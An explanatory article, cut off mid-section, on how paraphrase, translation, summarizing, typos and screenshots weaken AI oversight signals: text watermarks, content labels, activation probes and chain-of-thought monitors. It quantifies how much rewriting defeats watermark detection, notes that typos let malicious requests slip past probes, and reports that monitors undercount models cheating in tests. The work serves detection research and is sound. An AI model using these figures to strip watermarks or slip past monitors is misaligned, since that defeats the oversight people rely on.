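# How Paraphrasing, Translation, Summarizing and Other Ordinary Processing Destroy the Evidence Used to Oversee AI

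## Oversight signals and how ordinary processing removes them

People who oversee AI systems rely mostly on oversight signals, which are traces from which a person or program infers what an AI system did or produced. For example, a statistical pattern in a text can show that a particular model wrote it, and the reasoning a model writes down before it acts can show what it was trying to do. The material that holds these traces often goes through ordinary processing, such as translation, shortening or conversion to another format, before anyone examines it. This processing can erase a trace or make it unreadable while leaving the content usable.

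Suppose an analyst asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, for an overview of a market. The English answer carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The analyst's firm works in German, so a colleague runs the answer through a separate translation program and pastes the result into a report. When a fact-checker later submits the report to Anthropic's watermark detector, it finds no watermark. The translation kept the meaning but replaced the words that carried the pattern, though nobody was trying to hide that a model wrote the text. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists translation among the reasons why text from Claude may carry no detectable mark.

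### Five signals and their carriers

A signal's carrier is the part of the material that holds the signal. The carrier and the operations that disturb it differ a good deal among the five kinds of signal in common use.

A text watermark lets a company test whether its own model helped write a passage. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the word choices that carry the watermark with a sentence about cold weather that could end equally well in "overcast" or "grey". A model normally uses a random number to make such a choice, but a watermarking model uses a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone who has the key can then check whether the choices in a long enough passage match it.

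File labels and media watermarks help establish where an image, recording or document came from. The usual label is a Content Credential (C2PA), a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin, stored in its metadata alongside the picture or sound. A media watermark consists of small changes to the pixels or audio samples themselves that people do not notice.

People without a watermark key can use an AI-text detector, such as the commercial product Pangram, which judges from style and word statistics whether a machine wrote a text. The signal is therefore the writing style itself, including the models' frequent use of the word "quietly", which Anthropic mentions.

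A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Operators use probes to catch malicious requests before the model responds. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) examines a common design in which the probe reads the activations only at the last token of the user's message (a token is a word or a piece of one). The direction of that one list of numbers, treated as a vector, carries the signal.

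A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a system's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) or the log of its actions, and flags problems. The wording of these records carries the signal. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, ranks chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal at present. It treats action monitoring as a minimum that is not enough on its own. Simple probes are only starting to come into production use.

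### Why the meaning survives and the evidence does not

A benign transformation is ordinary processing that keeps the content usable and that nobody intends as a way to evade oversight. The definition includes intent because the same operation can be benign or an attack. David and colleagues, who studied the typing slips of hurried users, remark that making the same slips deliberately would be an attack that takes almost no effort. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of voluntary rules for companies that must mark AI output, similarly lists compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation cycles as typical processing and treats malicious behavior separately.

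Such processing is common. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) notes that people often rewrite machine text to suit an application or a preferred style, and identifies paraphrasing and translation as major remaining challenges for detection. David and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar.

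Processing can preserve meaning while removing evidence because the evidence is often carried by details that a reader does not need. Watermarks use such details deliberately. To leave a text's meaning unchanged, a watermark has to rely on choices between equivalent wordings, such as "overcast" and "grey", and translation does not preserve those choices. Metadata has the same weakness, since it is not visible in a photograph and a screenshot captures only what the screen shows. A summary of an agent's log tends to keep the result and omit the passing remark that a monitor would have flagged. Typing errors work differently because they leave every important detail in the message, and a human reader corrects them easily. But in experiments by David and colleagues, the model's activations at the misspelled word changed direction by 43 to 56 degrees, so a probe reading them there receives inputs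 unlike its training data.

Information theory sets a ceiling on what any detector can achieve afterwards. Let S be the fact in question (say, whether Claude wrote a text), X the original material and T(X) the same material after processing. The data-processing inequality is

I(S; T(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing the material reduces uncertainty about the fact. The inequality means that processing cannot add information about where the material came from. If half the texts in a pile come from Claude, learning whether a given text is one of them provides one bit of information. A watermark that a key-holder can read without error supplies the whole bit. If a rewrite removes every trace of the watermark and nothing else in the text indicates its origin, no information remains and the best possible detector can only guess. The inequality holds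 as long as the processing uses only the material, with no separate knowledge of the fact. For a watermark, both sides of the inequality must also assume that the detector already has the key.

The inequality does not measure how much evidence a particular operation destroys, and some operations destroy none. A zip archive is unreadable to the eye, for example, but anyone can unpack it and recover every character. The inequality also limits only the best possible detector. A real detector may perform far below that limit, and may even do better on a copy with corrected spelling than on the original. Finally, the inequality applies only to the processed copy, and the original answer may still exist in a server log with all its evidence intact.

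### Destroyed, misread and false evidence

Evidence is destroyed when no detector could recover it from the transformed material. For example, a screenshot of a labeled photograph captures the pixels but not the signed record in the original file's metadata, so even better software could not recover that record from the screenshot.

Evidence is misread when it is still present but the existing detector no longer reads it correctly. David and colleagues gave a probe messages with about three common typos each, and it missed roughly an eighth of the malicious messages it had caught before. A typo's effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so the researchers appended a short fixed piece of text to the user's message and had the probe read there, a few tokens past the typos. This recovered 95% of the loss without changing what the user typed.

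It can be hard to tell whether a signal is gone or the detector is missing it. In the German report, a second program chose the words without the key, so a detector that checks them against the key should find only chance agreement. But a translator may well render "overcast" and "grey" differently, in which case some trace of the original choices passes into the German, where a better method might find it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) summarizes earlier results on this type of watermark. Paraphrase and translation substantially reduce detectability, which is compatible with either explanation, while the watermark largely survives light edits.

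A transformation can also produce false evidence by adding a signal to material that did not have one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of communications teams that use Claude to clean up, translate or format press releases that people drafted, which might add an AI signature to them. The risk varies by task because the watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. Correcting grammar and punctuation may leave too few of these words for the watermark to register, but in a translation Claude chooses every word, and Anthropic confirms that the result carries a watermark. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the new mark is good evidence only that Claude handled the text. The error is to treat it as evidence that Claude composed the text.

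The distinction matters mainly because each problem has a different remedy. Better detectors can recover misread evidence. Destroyed evidence can be recovered only from a copy or record that someone kept elsewhere. The remedy for false evidence is to interpret positive results more carefully.

### What "nothing found" is worth

A detector that finds nothing gives the same output whether the trace was lost in processing or never existed. The help page on Claude's marks lists several reasons why a detector may find no mark in Claude's output. The model may predate marking, the passage may be too short, someone may have paraphrased the text or mixed it into other writing, or a conversion, re-save or screenshot may have stripped a file's metadata. A person may also have written every word. Because the detector can't distinguish these cases, Anthropic warns against treating a missing mark as proof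 that no AI was involved. Monitors have the same limitation. When AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, used one to count how often models cheated in its tests, it presented the counts as lower bounds, since a case the monitor misses looks the same as no cheating.

The value of a negative result therefore depends on the detector's error rates. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors fairly, researchers fix the FPR at a tolerable level and report the TPR at that level.

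Suppose a detector gives five human texts scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five machine texts scores of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. An alarm at 6 or above flags one human text and four machine texts, so the TPR is 80% at an FPR of 20%. The other common measure, AUROC (also AUC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here 24 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.96. If someone rewords the machine texts and their scores fall to 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, 21 pairs are still in order and AUROC slips to 0.84, while the TPR at the same threshold halves to 40%.

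AUROC can hide a loss in this way because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. This happened on real data with the probe that David and colleagues tested. Typing slips lowered its AUROC from 0.998 to 0.9925, a change that most readers would overlook, but they lowered its TPR at an FPR of 1% from 97.4% to 85.4%. At that FPR, the probe missed 26 of every 1,000 malicious messages without the slips and 146 with them.

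Operators insist on a low false positive rate because, at scale, even a small rate produces many wrong accusations. OpenAI gave this reason in 2024 when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it. At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written essays.

When processing removes a watermark, a negative result becomes weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, even though the detector reports it in the same way. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 reports, 500 written by people and 500 by a model that watermarks its text. It wrongly flags 1% of the human reports and catches 95% of the watermarked ones, so it passes 495 human reports and 25 machine-written ones. A report that passes then has about a 5% chance of being machine-written. If translation cuts the detection rate to 10% and leaves the false positive rate unchanged, 450 machine-written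 reports pass along with the 495 human ones, and the chance rises to 48%.

These numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot currently replace them with real ones for a commercial text watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published how it calibrates its detector, and Anthropic's detector is open only to selected groups such as regulators, media and researchers. The fact-checker with the German report can run the check but cannot tell what it means if the check finds no watermark.

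### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required marks of this kind since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The technical means must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

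The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act and adds no duties to it. Companies that sign can rely on the Code's measures, while others must show compliance by other means. Anthropic counted around 190 signatories in August. By 18 November, the Commission's list had grown to 266, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

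Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, AI tools don't have to mark text when they correct grammar, convert formats, apply technical compression or translate, because the guidelines treat these as standard editing or minor alteration. Summaries do need a mark, as does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. The translation program in the German case may therefore effectively remove one company's mark and lawfully add none of its own. The provider whose system generated the original text is responsible for making its mark robust to common alterations, again as far as is feasible.

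The law also covers only some of the evidence that overseers use, namely watermarks and file labels. The Code makes detection without a mark optional because its drafters did not consider the technique mature enough. Article 50(2) does not deal with probes, and the guidelines place chain of thought outside the article's scope as an intermediate processing step.

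## How editing and translation weaken text watermarks

A text watermark consists of many matches between the words of a text and a secret key. A single match proves nothing, because any text matches the key some of the time by chance, so a detector adds up hundreds of them. Rewriting removes these matches a few at a time, so whether the watermark survives depends on how many the text had at the start and how many each changed word removes.

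### The green-list watermark

The easiest scheme to follow is the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which researchers still use as a baseline. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues summarize it in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Before the model picks a token, the watermarking software combines the secret key with the token or tokens just before it to make a seed, the starting number that determines a random number generator's output. The generator uses the seed to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, so the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same split. The green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, commonly a quarter or a half. The software then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, and the model makes its choice. If "overcast" is green after "cold and", the model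 becomes more likely to write it there. After other words the lists are different, and "grey" may be green instead.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists at each position of the finished text and counts the green tokens. Let G be that count and T the number of tokens scored. A writer without the key lands on green at a rate of about γ, so the expected count is γT. The detector expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

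z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has T = 400 tokens and the green fraction is γ = 0.5. If a person wrote it, it should contain about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 260 gives z = 6, which would occur by chance in about one in a billion human texts. An operator who tolerates a false positive rate of 1% sets the threshold at z = 2.33. A threshold of z = 4 should produce about one false positive in 30,000 human texts.

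### Tournament sampling in Gemini and Claude

Pushing a model toward green tokens changes what it tends to write. SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, avoids most of this distortion. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, which determines a series of scoring functions. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The model then draws candidates from its ordinary probabilities. With three scoring functions, it draws eight candidates, and the same token may appear several times. The candidates are paired, and the one in each pair with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties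 broken at random. The second round uses the second function, and so on until one candidate remains and becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates per token if run literally, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them.

A tournament with a single round shows why the reader sees no bias. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the model draws two candidates. If the scoring function gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to three quarters. With the scores reversed, it falls to one quarter. Across many contexts these cases balance, and "overcast" keeps its original probability of one half. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key.

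The detector averages these scores over every token and every round:

Score = (1 / mT) Σ g

Here m is the number of rounds, T is the number of tokens, and g is the 0 or 1 that a token receives in a given round. The score averages about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. It works like the green-list count, except that each token provides up to 30 values instead of one. Later rounds add less than early ones because each round narrows the remaining choice of tokens.

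### How a changed word dilutes the score

If an editor changes "overcast" to "gloomy", the detector checks a word the model didn't choose. "Gloomy" is also now part of the context for the next few positions, so the detector rebuilds the wrong lists for them, and one replacement can spoil several scores.

Let each score depend on the word itself and on the h words before it. (The calculation treats words and tokens as the same thing.) A score survives only if all h + 1 of those words are unchanged. If an editor replaces each word independently with probability p, a share (1 − p)^(h+1) of the scores survives. The spoiled scores become coin flips, which add nothing to the surplus on average, so the expected z shrinks by the same factor:

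z after editing = z × (1 − p)^(h+1)

If an editor replaces 15% of the words in the 400-word text whose z is 6, then with h = 1 about 72% of the scores survive and z falls to about 4.3, which is still strong evidence. With h = 4, as in SynthID-Text, only 44% survive and z falls to about 2.7. On average that is still above the alarm threshold of 2.33, but an operator who requires z = 4 would miss roughly nine in ten such texts.

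More text can make up for the loss. The surplus of green words grows in proportion to the length of the text, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so z also grows with the square root. Raising z from 2.7 back to 4 takes about 2.3 times as much text, or some 900 words edited at the same rate.

By this arithmetic, the best choice would be h = 0, which means using one fixed green list throughout. Designers mostly avoid this because, as Gloaguen and colleagues note, fixed lists are much less secure.

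The formula assumes that edits fall at random, but real edits don't. Suppose the 60 changed words make up a single paragraph. With h = 4, this spoils the scores of those 60 words and the next four. The other 84% of scores survive, so z is 5.0 rather than the 2.7 the formula gives. Replacing every fifth word, by contrast, leaves no run of five unchanged words, so every score is lost, although for p = 0.2 the formula predicts that a third survive. Rewriters also usually keep names, numbers and technical terms, which carry little of the watermark, and change the freely chosen words, which carry most of it. This makes the loss larger than the formula suggests.

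### What remains after paraphrase and back-translation

Ordinary rewriting changes much more than 15% of a text. In *MarkTune* (2025), Zhao, Wu and Block measured the change with an edit ratio, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements between two versions relative to the length of the text. They ran watermarked texts through Dipper, a paraphrasing model with adjustable strength, and through a program that translated them into French and back. Depending on the watermark, the mild Dipper setting changed 44% to 50% of the tokens and the strong setting 76% to 88%. The French round trip changed 39% to 52%.

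Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generated each text as a 200-token continuation of a news article. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Gumbel-max, an older watermarking method related to SynthID-Text, dates back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

| Watermark | Original text | Mild paraphrase | French round trip | Strong paraphrase |
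|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, gentler setting | 96.4% | 14.2% | 24.2% | 2.6% |
| Green list, stronger setting | 99.8% | 37.2% | 55.2% | 3.8% |
| SynthID-Text | 98.6% | 57.6% | 81.8% | 7.4% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.0% | 74.8% | 84.6% | 14.6% |

After the strong paraphrase, all four watermarks are close to useless, since random guessing would catch 1%. Much of the watermarked text is still detectable after the milder operations, especially with the last two watermarks. Detection also depends on which model generated the text. With Llama2-7B, SynthID-Text's detection rate was about the same after the mild paraphrase (55.2%) but much lower after translation into French and back (61.2%).

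The same experiments show how much detection depends on where the edits fall. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a random half of the words with synonyms, the detection rate for SynthID-Text on Qwen3-4B fell to 18.2%. The mild paraphrase changed nearly as many tokens (46%), but the detection rate was 57.6%. Translating the text into French and back changed 39% of the tokens and lowered detection only slightly more than replacing a random 20% of the words with synonyms, which left the rate at 84.6%. A paraphrase evidently keeps some phrases whole, which preserves the watermark scores inside them.

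Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already explained in 2023, in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, that paraphrases tend to carry over fragments of the original, so a green-list watermark becomes detectable again once the detector has enough text. After people thoroughly paraphrased the watermarked texts, detection took about 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

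Gloaguen and colleagues later found similar results when they watermarked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in words in no fixed order. Their detector is the ordinary green-list test with one preceding token as context. At about 300 tokens and a false positive rate of 1%, detection remained strong until about 30% of the words had been deleted or replaced. By the dilution formula, about half the scores remain at that point. Paraphrasing by GPT-5 mini and a round trip through Chinese by GPT-5 nano weakened detection more, but it recovered with longer texts.

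If a detector can find the watermark again in longer text, that is a sign that rewriting has weakened the evidence without destroying it. No amount of text is enough if none of the scores survive. If half survive, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same z, and if a tenth survive, it needs a hundred times as much.

Back-translation is also an easier test for a watermark to survive than translation, because many of the original words reappear when the text is translated back into English. A text left in French or German shares little with the original beyond names, numbers and loanwords. The 81.8% for SynthID-Text is therefore no reason to expect a detector to find Claude's watermark in the analyst's German report.

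### Repeated paraphrase and summarizing

Summarizing also weakens a watermark by shortening the text. If a summary were a tenth as long as the original, z would fall from 6 to 1.9, even if every sentence were copied word for word.

Few experiments cover summarizing. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The watermark in this paper comes from a written instruction in the prompt, so adding it doesn't require access to the model's internals. ICML, a machine-learning conference, used a watermark of this kind in 2026 to identify 795 peer reviews as machine-written. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to follow three such instructions in answers of up to 600 tokens. The instructions were to use words from a secret list, to use words that begin with certain letters, and to write sentences whose first letters spell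 out a secret string.

AUROC started above 0.99 for all three watermarks. One paraphrase by a language model lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.90, and three in a row lowered it to between 0.80 and 0.87. Two of the three watermarks had a higher AUROC after the second paraphrase than after the first, so small differences between rounds probably mean little. Translating the text into French and back lowered AUROC less than a single paraphrase did, to between 0.93 and 0.98.

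Summarizing the answer and then expanding it to full length did the most damage, and the amount depended on the carrier. The letter preference kept an AUROC of 0.89 and the word list 0.76, but the spelled-out string fell to 0.60, not far above chance. That string depends on the order and number of the sentences, and summarizing merges some sentences and drops others. Translation mostly preserves both order and number, so the same string scored 0.98 after translation into French and back.

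AUROC understates the loss here, as it did for the probe under typing errors. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector missed 6% or fewer of the watermarked texts before rewriting. After a plain paraphrase, it missed 55% of those with the word-list mark, 37% of those with the letter preference and 39% of those with the spelled-out string. The paraphrases kept almost all of the original content, with an average retention score above 4.9 out of 5.

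### Why the same edit hurts some watermarks more

The clearest reason some watermarks survive editing better than others is that their original scores are further above the detection threshold. Suppose one watermark gives an average z-score of 5 and another gives 10. At a false positive rate of 1%, detectors catch nearly every unedited text with either watermark. If paraphrasing cuts the scores to 28% of their original values, the averages fall to 1.4 and 2.8, and detection falls to about 18% and 68%. Differences in this margin probably explain much of the gap between the green lists and SynthID-Text in the table, where every scheme has a detection rate above 96% before editing.

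Some detectors must also work out which tokens carry the watermark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek trained a preference for green words into a few components of the model, which are active for only some tokens. To find those tokens, the detector runs the suspect text through its own copy of the model. A paraphrase changes both the green words and the components the text activates, so the detector checks some of the wrong tokens. A single paraphrase by Qwen2.5-7B cut detection from 95.3% to 34.9% for texts by OLMoE, a small open model, and from 91.6% to 57.0% for texts by DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark, so paraphrasing added almost no false positives.

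Zhao and colleagues developed a watermark that also sits in the model's weights, but its detector scores the text as a whole and uses no window of preceding words. It caught 85.2% of Qwen3-4B's texts after the mild paraphrase, more than any watermark in the table. Yet when the researchers deleted a fifth of the words at random it caught 48.4%, while SynthID-Text kept 89.0%. So there is no single ranking of watermarks by robustness. (Some schemes tie the mark to the meaning of a sentence specifically to withstand paraphrase.)

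Even the comparison within the table is imperfect because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, the tools did not change every watermark's text equally. The strong paraphrase, for example, altered 76% of the tokens in SynthID-Text's output and 87% in the stronger green list's output.

### Short, factual and code passages

Some texts carry little evidence of a watermark even before anyone edits them, most simply because they are short. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built for their own watermark caught 41.4% of unedited 50-token texts by Qwen3-4B, 73.6% at 100 tokens, 96.4% at 200 and 99.2% at 400. An email of two or three sentences may be too short to check even if nobody has edited it.

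The other cause of a weak watermark is a lack of choice. If the model is certain of the next word, every candidate in the tournament is the same word, so it wins whatever score the key assigns to it. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Dathathri and colleagues describe such cases as low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens.

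The results for the gentler green list show this effect. With Qwen3-4B, the detector caught 96.4% of news continuations but only 71.0% of answers to general questions, which were considerably more predictable. With Llama2-7B, run at a setting that allows more randomness, the answers were less predictable than the news continuations, and detection was slightly better for the answers.

Code is an extreme case because a program breaks if the model picks the wrong symbol. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a mark than most prose, but says Claude can still choose words freely in places such as comments. Anthropic also warns that six older Claude models may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, which control how freely the model chooses words.

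Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Most of the experiments above used small open models. A leading commercial model may therefore start with less watermark evidence per word, and the same paraphrase would then leave less than the table suggests.

### What Anthropic and Google say their marks survive

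Anthropic's statements about Claude are consistent with this but include no detection rates. The watermark remains in text that someone copies and pastes. Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but that a rewrite that replaces every word will.

Mixing marked text with other writing weakens the mark even if every marked word is unchanged. If the 400 watermarked words with z = 6 become part of a 1,600-word report, the surplus remains 60 green words but the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20, so z for the whole report is 3.

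Anthropic adds that it is arguable whether text still counts as AI-generated after a complete rewrite. That is reasonable if a person has rethought and rewritten every sentence. It is much less convincing for machine translation, which can replace every word of Claude's answer but keep its claims, structure and mistakes.

Google DeepMind stated in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that SynthID-Text performs well after cropping, changes to a few words and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation into another language can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Han, Li and colleagues, however, found in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) that paraphrasing, back-translation and copying passages into other text can all significantly degrade detection. The two accounts may be compatible, because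 "mild" covers a wide range of paraphrasing and detection depends heavily on text length. But when Zhao and colleagues tested 200-token texts marked by SynthID-Text, the detector missed about two in five after paraphrasing at the mild setting.

### When one mark replaces another

The program that rewrites a text may add a watermark of its own. If Claude translates an article that Gemini wrote, Google's mark is likely to disappear and Anthropic's to replace it. Google's detector would then find no mark, and Anthropic's would correctly indicate that Claude was probably involved but would not reveal Gemini's role, since Anthropic's key cannot detect another company's mark. Zhao and colleagues tested whether wrong keys could detect their own watermark by trying ten of them on marked texts. Each wrong key flagged between 0.8% and 1.4% of the texts, close to the 1% false-positive rate for which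 the threshold was set.

Partial rewriting is harder to reason about, because the old and new marks do not trade places evenly. An old score survives only if the word and its whole context are unchanged. A new score needs only one word that the second model chose freely, since the context it used is right there in the finished text. Take a 400-word text, let each mark give z = 6 at full strength, and let both use four preceding words. If the second model replaces words at random places, the dilution formula gives these averages:

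| Share of words the second model chooses | z for the first mark | z for the second mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 4.8 |

At 30%, both averages are below 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Most such texts would score too low for either detector to flag, although the two models wrote every word between them. This is an idealized calculation, not a measurement, and clustered edits would preserve more of the first watermark. Still, it suggests that moderate editing by a second model can leave a text with no detectable watermark.

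The last column also applies when Claude edits a person's writing, which has no earlier watermark to lose. Light proofreading that changes one word in ten of a 400-word essay adds only 0.6 to z. A rewrite that changes 80% of the words brings z to 4.8, and the detector will probably report Claude's involvement even though all the ideas came from a person.

Human authors who use Claude to edit their work are more likely to be flagged by a watermark detector when the text is long. If Claude changes 30% of the words in a 400-word essay, the expected z-score is 1.8, and the detector will usually miss the watermark. Changing the same share of a 4,000-word report gives an expected z-score of about 5.7, which is above even the strict threshold of 4.

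## Text watermarks built to survive rewriting

The simplest way to make a watermark more robust is to let each score depend on fewer preceding words, but this also makes the watermark harder to keep secret. If the green list after "cold" is always the same, anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can count which words follow "cold" unusually often and reconstruct the list. They could then also put the watermark on text that no model wrote. Sequences of four words recur much less often, so lists that depend on four words are harder to reconstruct. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* describes this trade-off between robustness and secrecy, with a single fixed list at one extreme. Designers have therefore looked for other ways to make watermarks robust, starting with the detector.

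### Searching for what survived

An edit can make a detector misread a watermark that is still in the text. *TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) watermarks pairs of neighboring tokens instead of single ones. Suppose a model writes the pairs "the weather", "was cold", "and overcast" and "all day", and an editor inserts "today" after "weather". A detector that pairs up words from the beginning now reads "today was", "cold and" and "overcast all", none of which the model chose as a pair, even though the original pairs are all still in the text.

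To recover it, the detector tries different ways of pairing up the tokens. At each token, it either skips the token and pays a penalty β, or scores it together with the token before. If s_t is the score of the pair that ends at token t, the best total so far is

D_t = max(D_{t−1} − β, D_{t−2} + s_t)

Skipping "today" incurs the penalty β once and restores all the later pairs. A low penalty would let the detector pick out pairs that score high by chance in any human text, so Chen and colleagues set β at 5, five times the standard deviation of an unmarked pair's score. The search still raises the scores of unmarked text, so they set the alarm threshold by running the same search on unmarked text.

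Pairs also make the watermark easier to detect, even in unedited text. Two fairly predictable words together offer about twice as much choice as one, so scoring pairs gives the detector half as many scores, each about twice as strong. The total signal stays about the same, but noise falls with the square root of the number of scores, so z rises by a factor of about √2.

The researchers had GPT-5 mini reword 30% of each passage written by a small Llama model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, pairing raised the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 59.0% to 72.3%. When GPT-5 mini instead translated 30% of each passage into another language and back, pairing raised the rate from 60.0% to 72.3%. Detection rates for two other watermarks rose by 14 to 19 percentage points.

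These gains probably come mostly from the mark starting out stronger rather than from the search, though the experiment does not separate the two effects. Before any editing, SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 71.8% without pairs and 87.5% with them. After rewording, it kept about 82% of its original rate without pairs and 83% with them. Pairing requires the generator to consider the possible second words for every candidate first word, but the software does this in one batch, and running time hardly changed in a test with conservative settings.

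WinMax, a detector from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, searches instead for the best-preserved stretch of a text. It calculates z for many windows and reports the highest value. In the earlier example of 400 marked words inside a 1,600-word report, z is 3 for the whole report but 6 for a window that covers exactly the marked words.

Each additional window is another chance for a false alarm. A 400-word window can go in 1,201 places in that report. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, a simple correction divides the 1% among all the windows, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.3. If the detector also tries every possible window length, it checks about 1.3 million windows and the threshold rises to about 5.7. The marked passage still exceeds it, but only barely. The correction is stricter than necessary because overlapping windows share most of their words. *ByteMark* (Wang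 and Li, 2026) suggests WinMax, with a threshold recalibrated for it, for systems that expect edited text.

Checking a document window by window helps when someone has pasted marked text into a longer document or edited only some paragraphs. It doesn't help when the edits are spread evenly, because a shorter window then has the same proportion of surviving scores but fewer of them in total. But a stronger mark makes a short stretch easier to find. In documents where only one span carried the SynthID-Text watermark, Chen and colleagues missed 23% of cases with single tokens and 5% with pairs.

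### Error-correcting codes

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a user number, which edits can garble. An error-correcting code protects the message by adding redundant bits. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a code that turns 7 message bits into 63 and can recover the message when up to 15 of the 63 are wrong. The software divides the vocabulary once into a list for 0 and a list for 1. Each of 63 consecutive tokens then carries one bit, and the software adjusts the model's probabilities so that the token comes from the correct list 90% of the time. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the software leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the detector gives that position no weight.

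Because the division of the vocabulary never changes, replacing one word cannot change the bits of its neighbors. This again makes the watermark more robust but less secret. An inserted word still shifts all the later bits, so the detector tries several starting points for each block of 63. When the researchers inserted 10% extra tokens into texts by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the detector caught 10.5% of texts without this search, 52.5% when it tried shifts of up to 10 tokens either way, and 69.5% with shifts of up to 20. The false positive rate rose from zero without the search to 0.8% and then 1.3%.

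Error correction can create false evidence, because a decoder that tolerates many errors can turn almost any text into some valid message. In one test, two earlier message-carrying schemes at their default settings flagged 73.3% and 92.5% of unmarked texts as watermarked. CORE-BREW avoids this by accepting a block only if it decodes to the message already expected there.

After paraphrasing by Dipper, CORE-BREW detected 56.7% of watermarked 500-token texts, compared with 48.5% for its predecessor, and the observed false positive rate stayed below 1%. It recovered only 39.7% of the embedded message's bits. Embedding more bits also reduces robustness, because a text that carries seven different 7-bit messages repeats each one fewer times. Even in unedited text, raising the total from 7 to 49 bits lowered the share of correct bits from 93% to 85%.

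The watermark's effect on text quality is hard to judge. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 8.5 to 15.3, more than with any of the three schemes in the comparison. Translations scored the same with and without the watermark, but this is weaker evidence that the watermark preserves quality if, as seems likely, translating left the model so little choice that the software skipped most positions.

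Kim and colleagues consider token edits and moderate paraphrasing, and say they do not claim robustness to arbitrary semantic rewriting. No error-correcting code could provide it. If a rewriter without the key replaces every word, each bit is right only half the time, by chance, so a 63-bit block contains about 31 errors, twice as many as the code can correct. With enough rewriting, any watermark that depends on exact tokens reaches this error rate, however much redundancy it has.

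### Marks tied to meaning

A semantic watermark gives similar scores to words with similar meanings, so replacing a word with a synonym or translation can preserve part of its original score. The Dual-Embedding Watermark (DEW) does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

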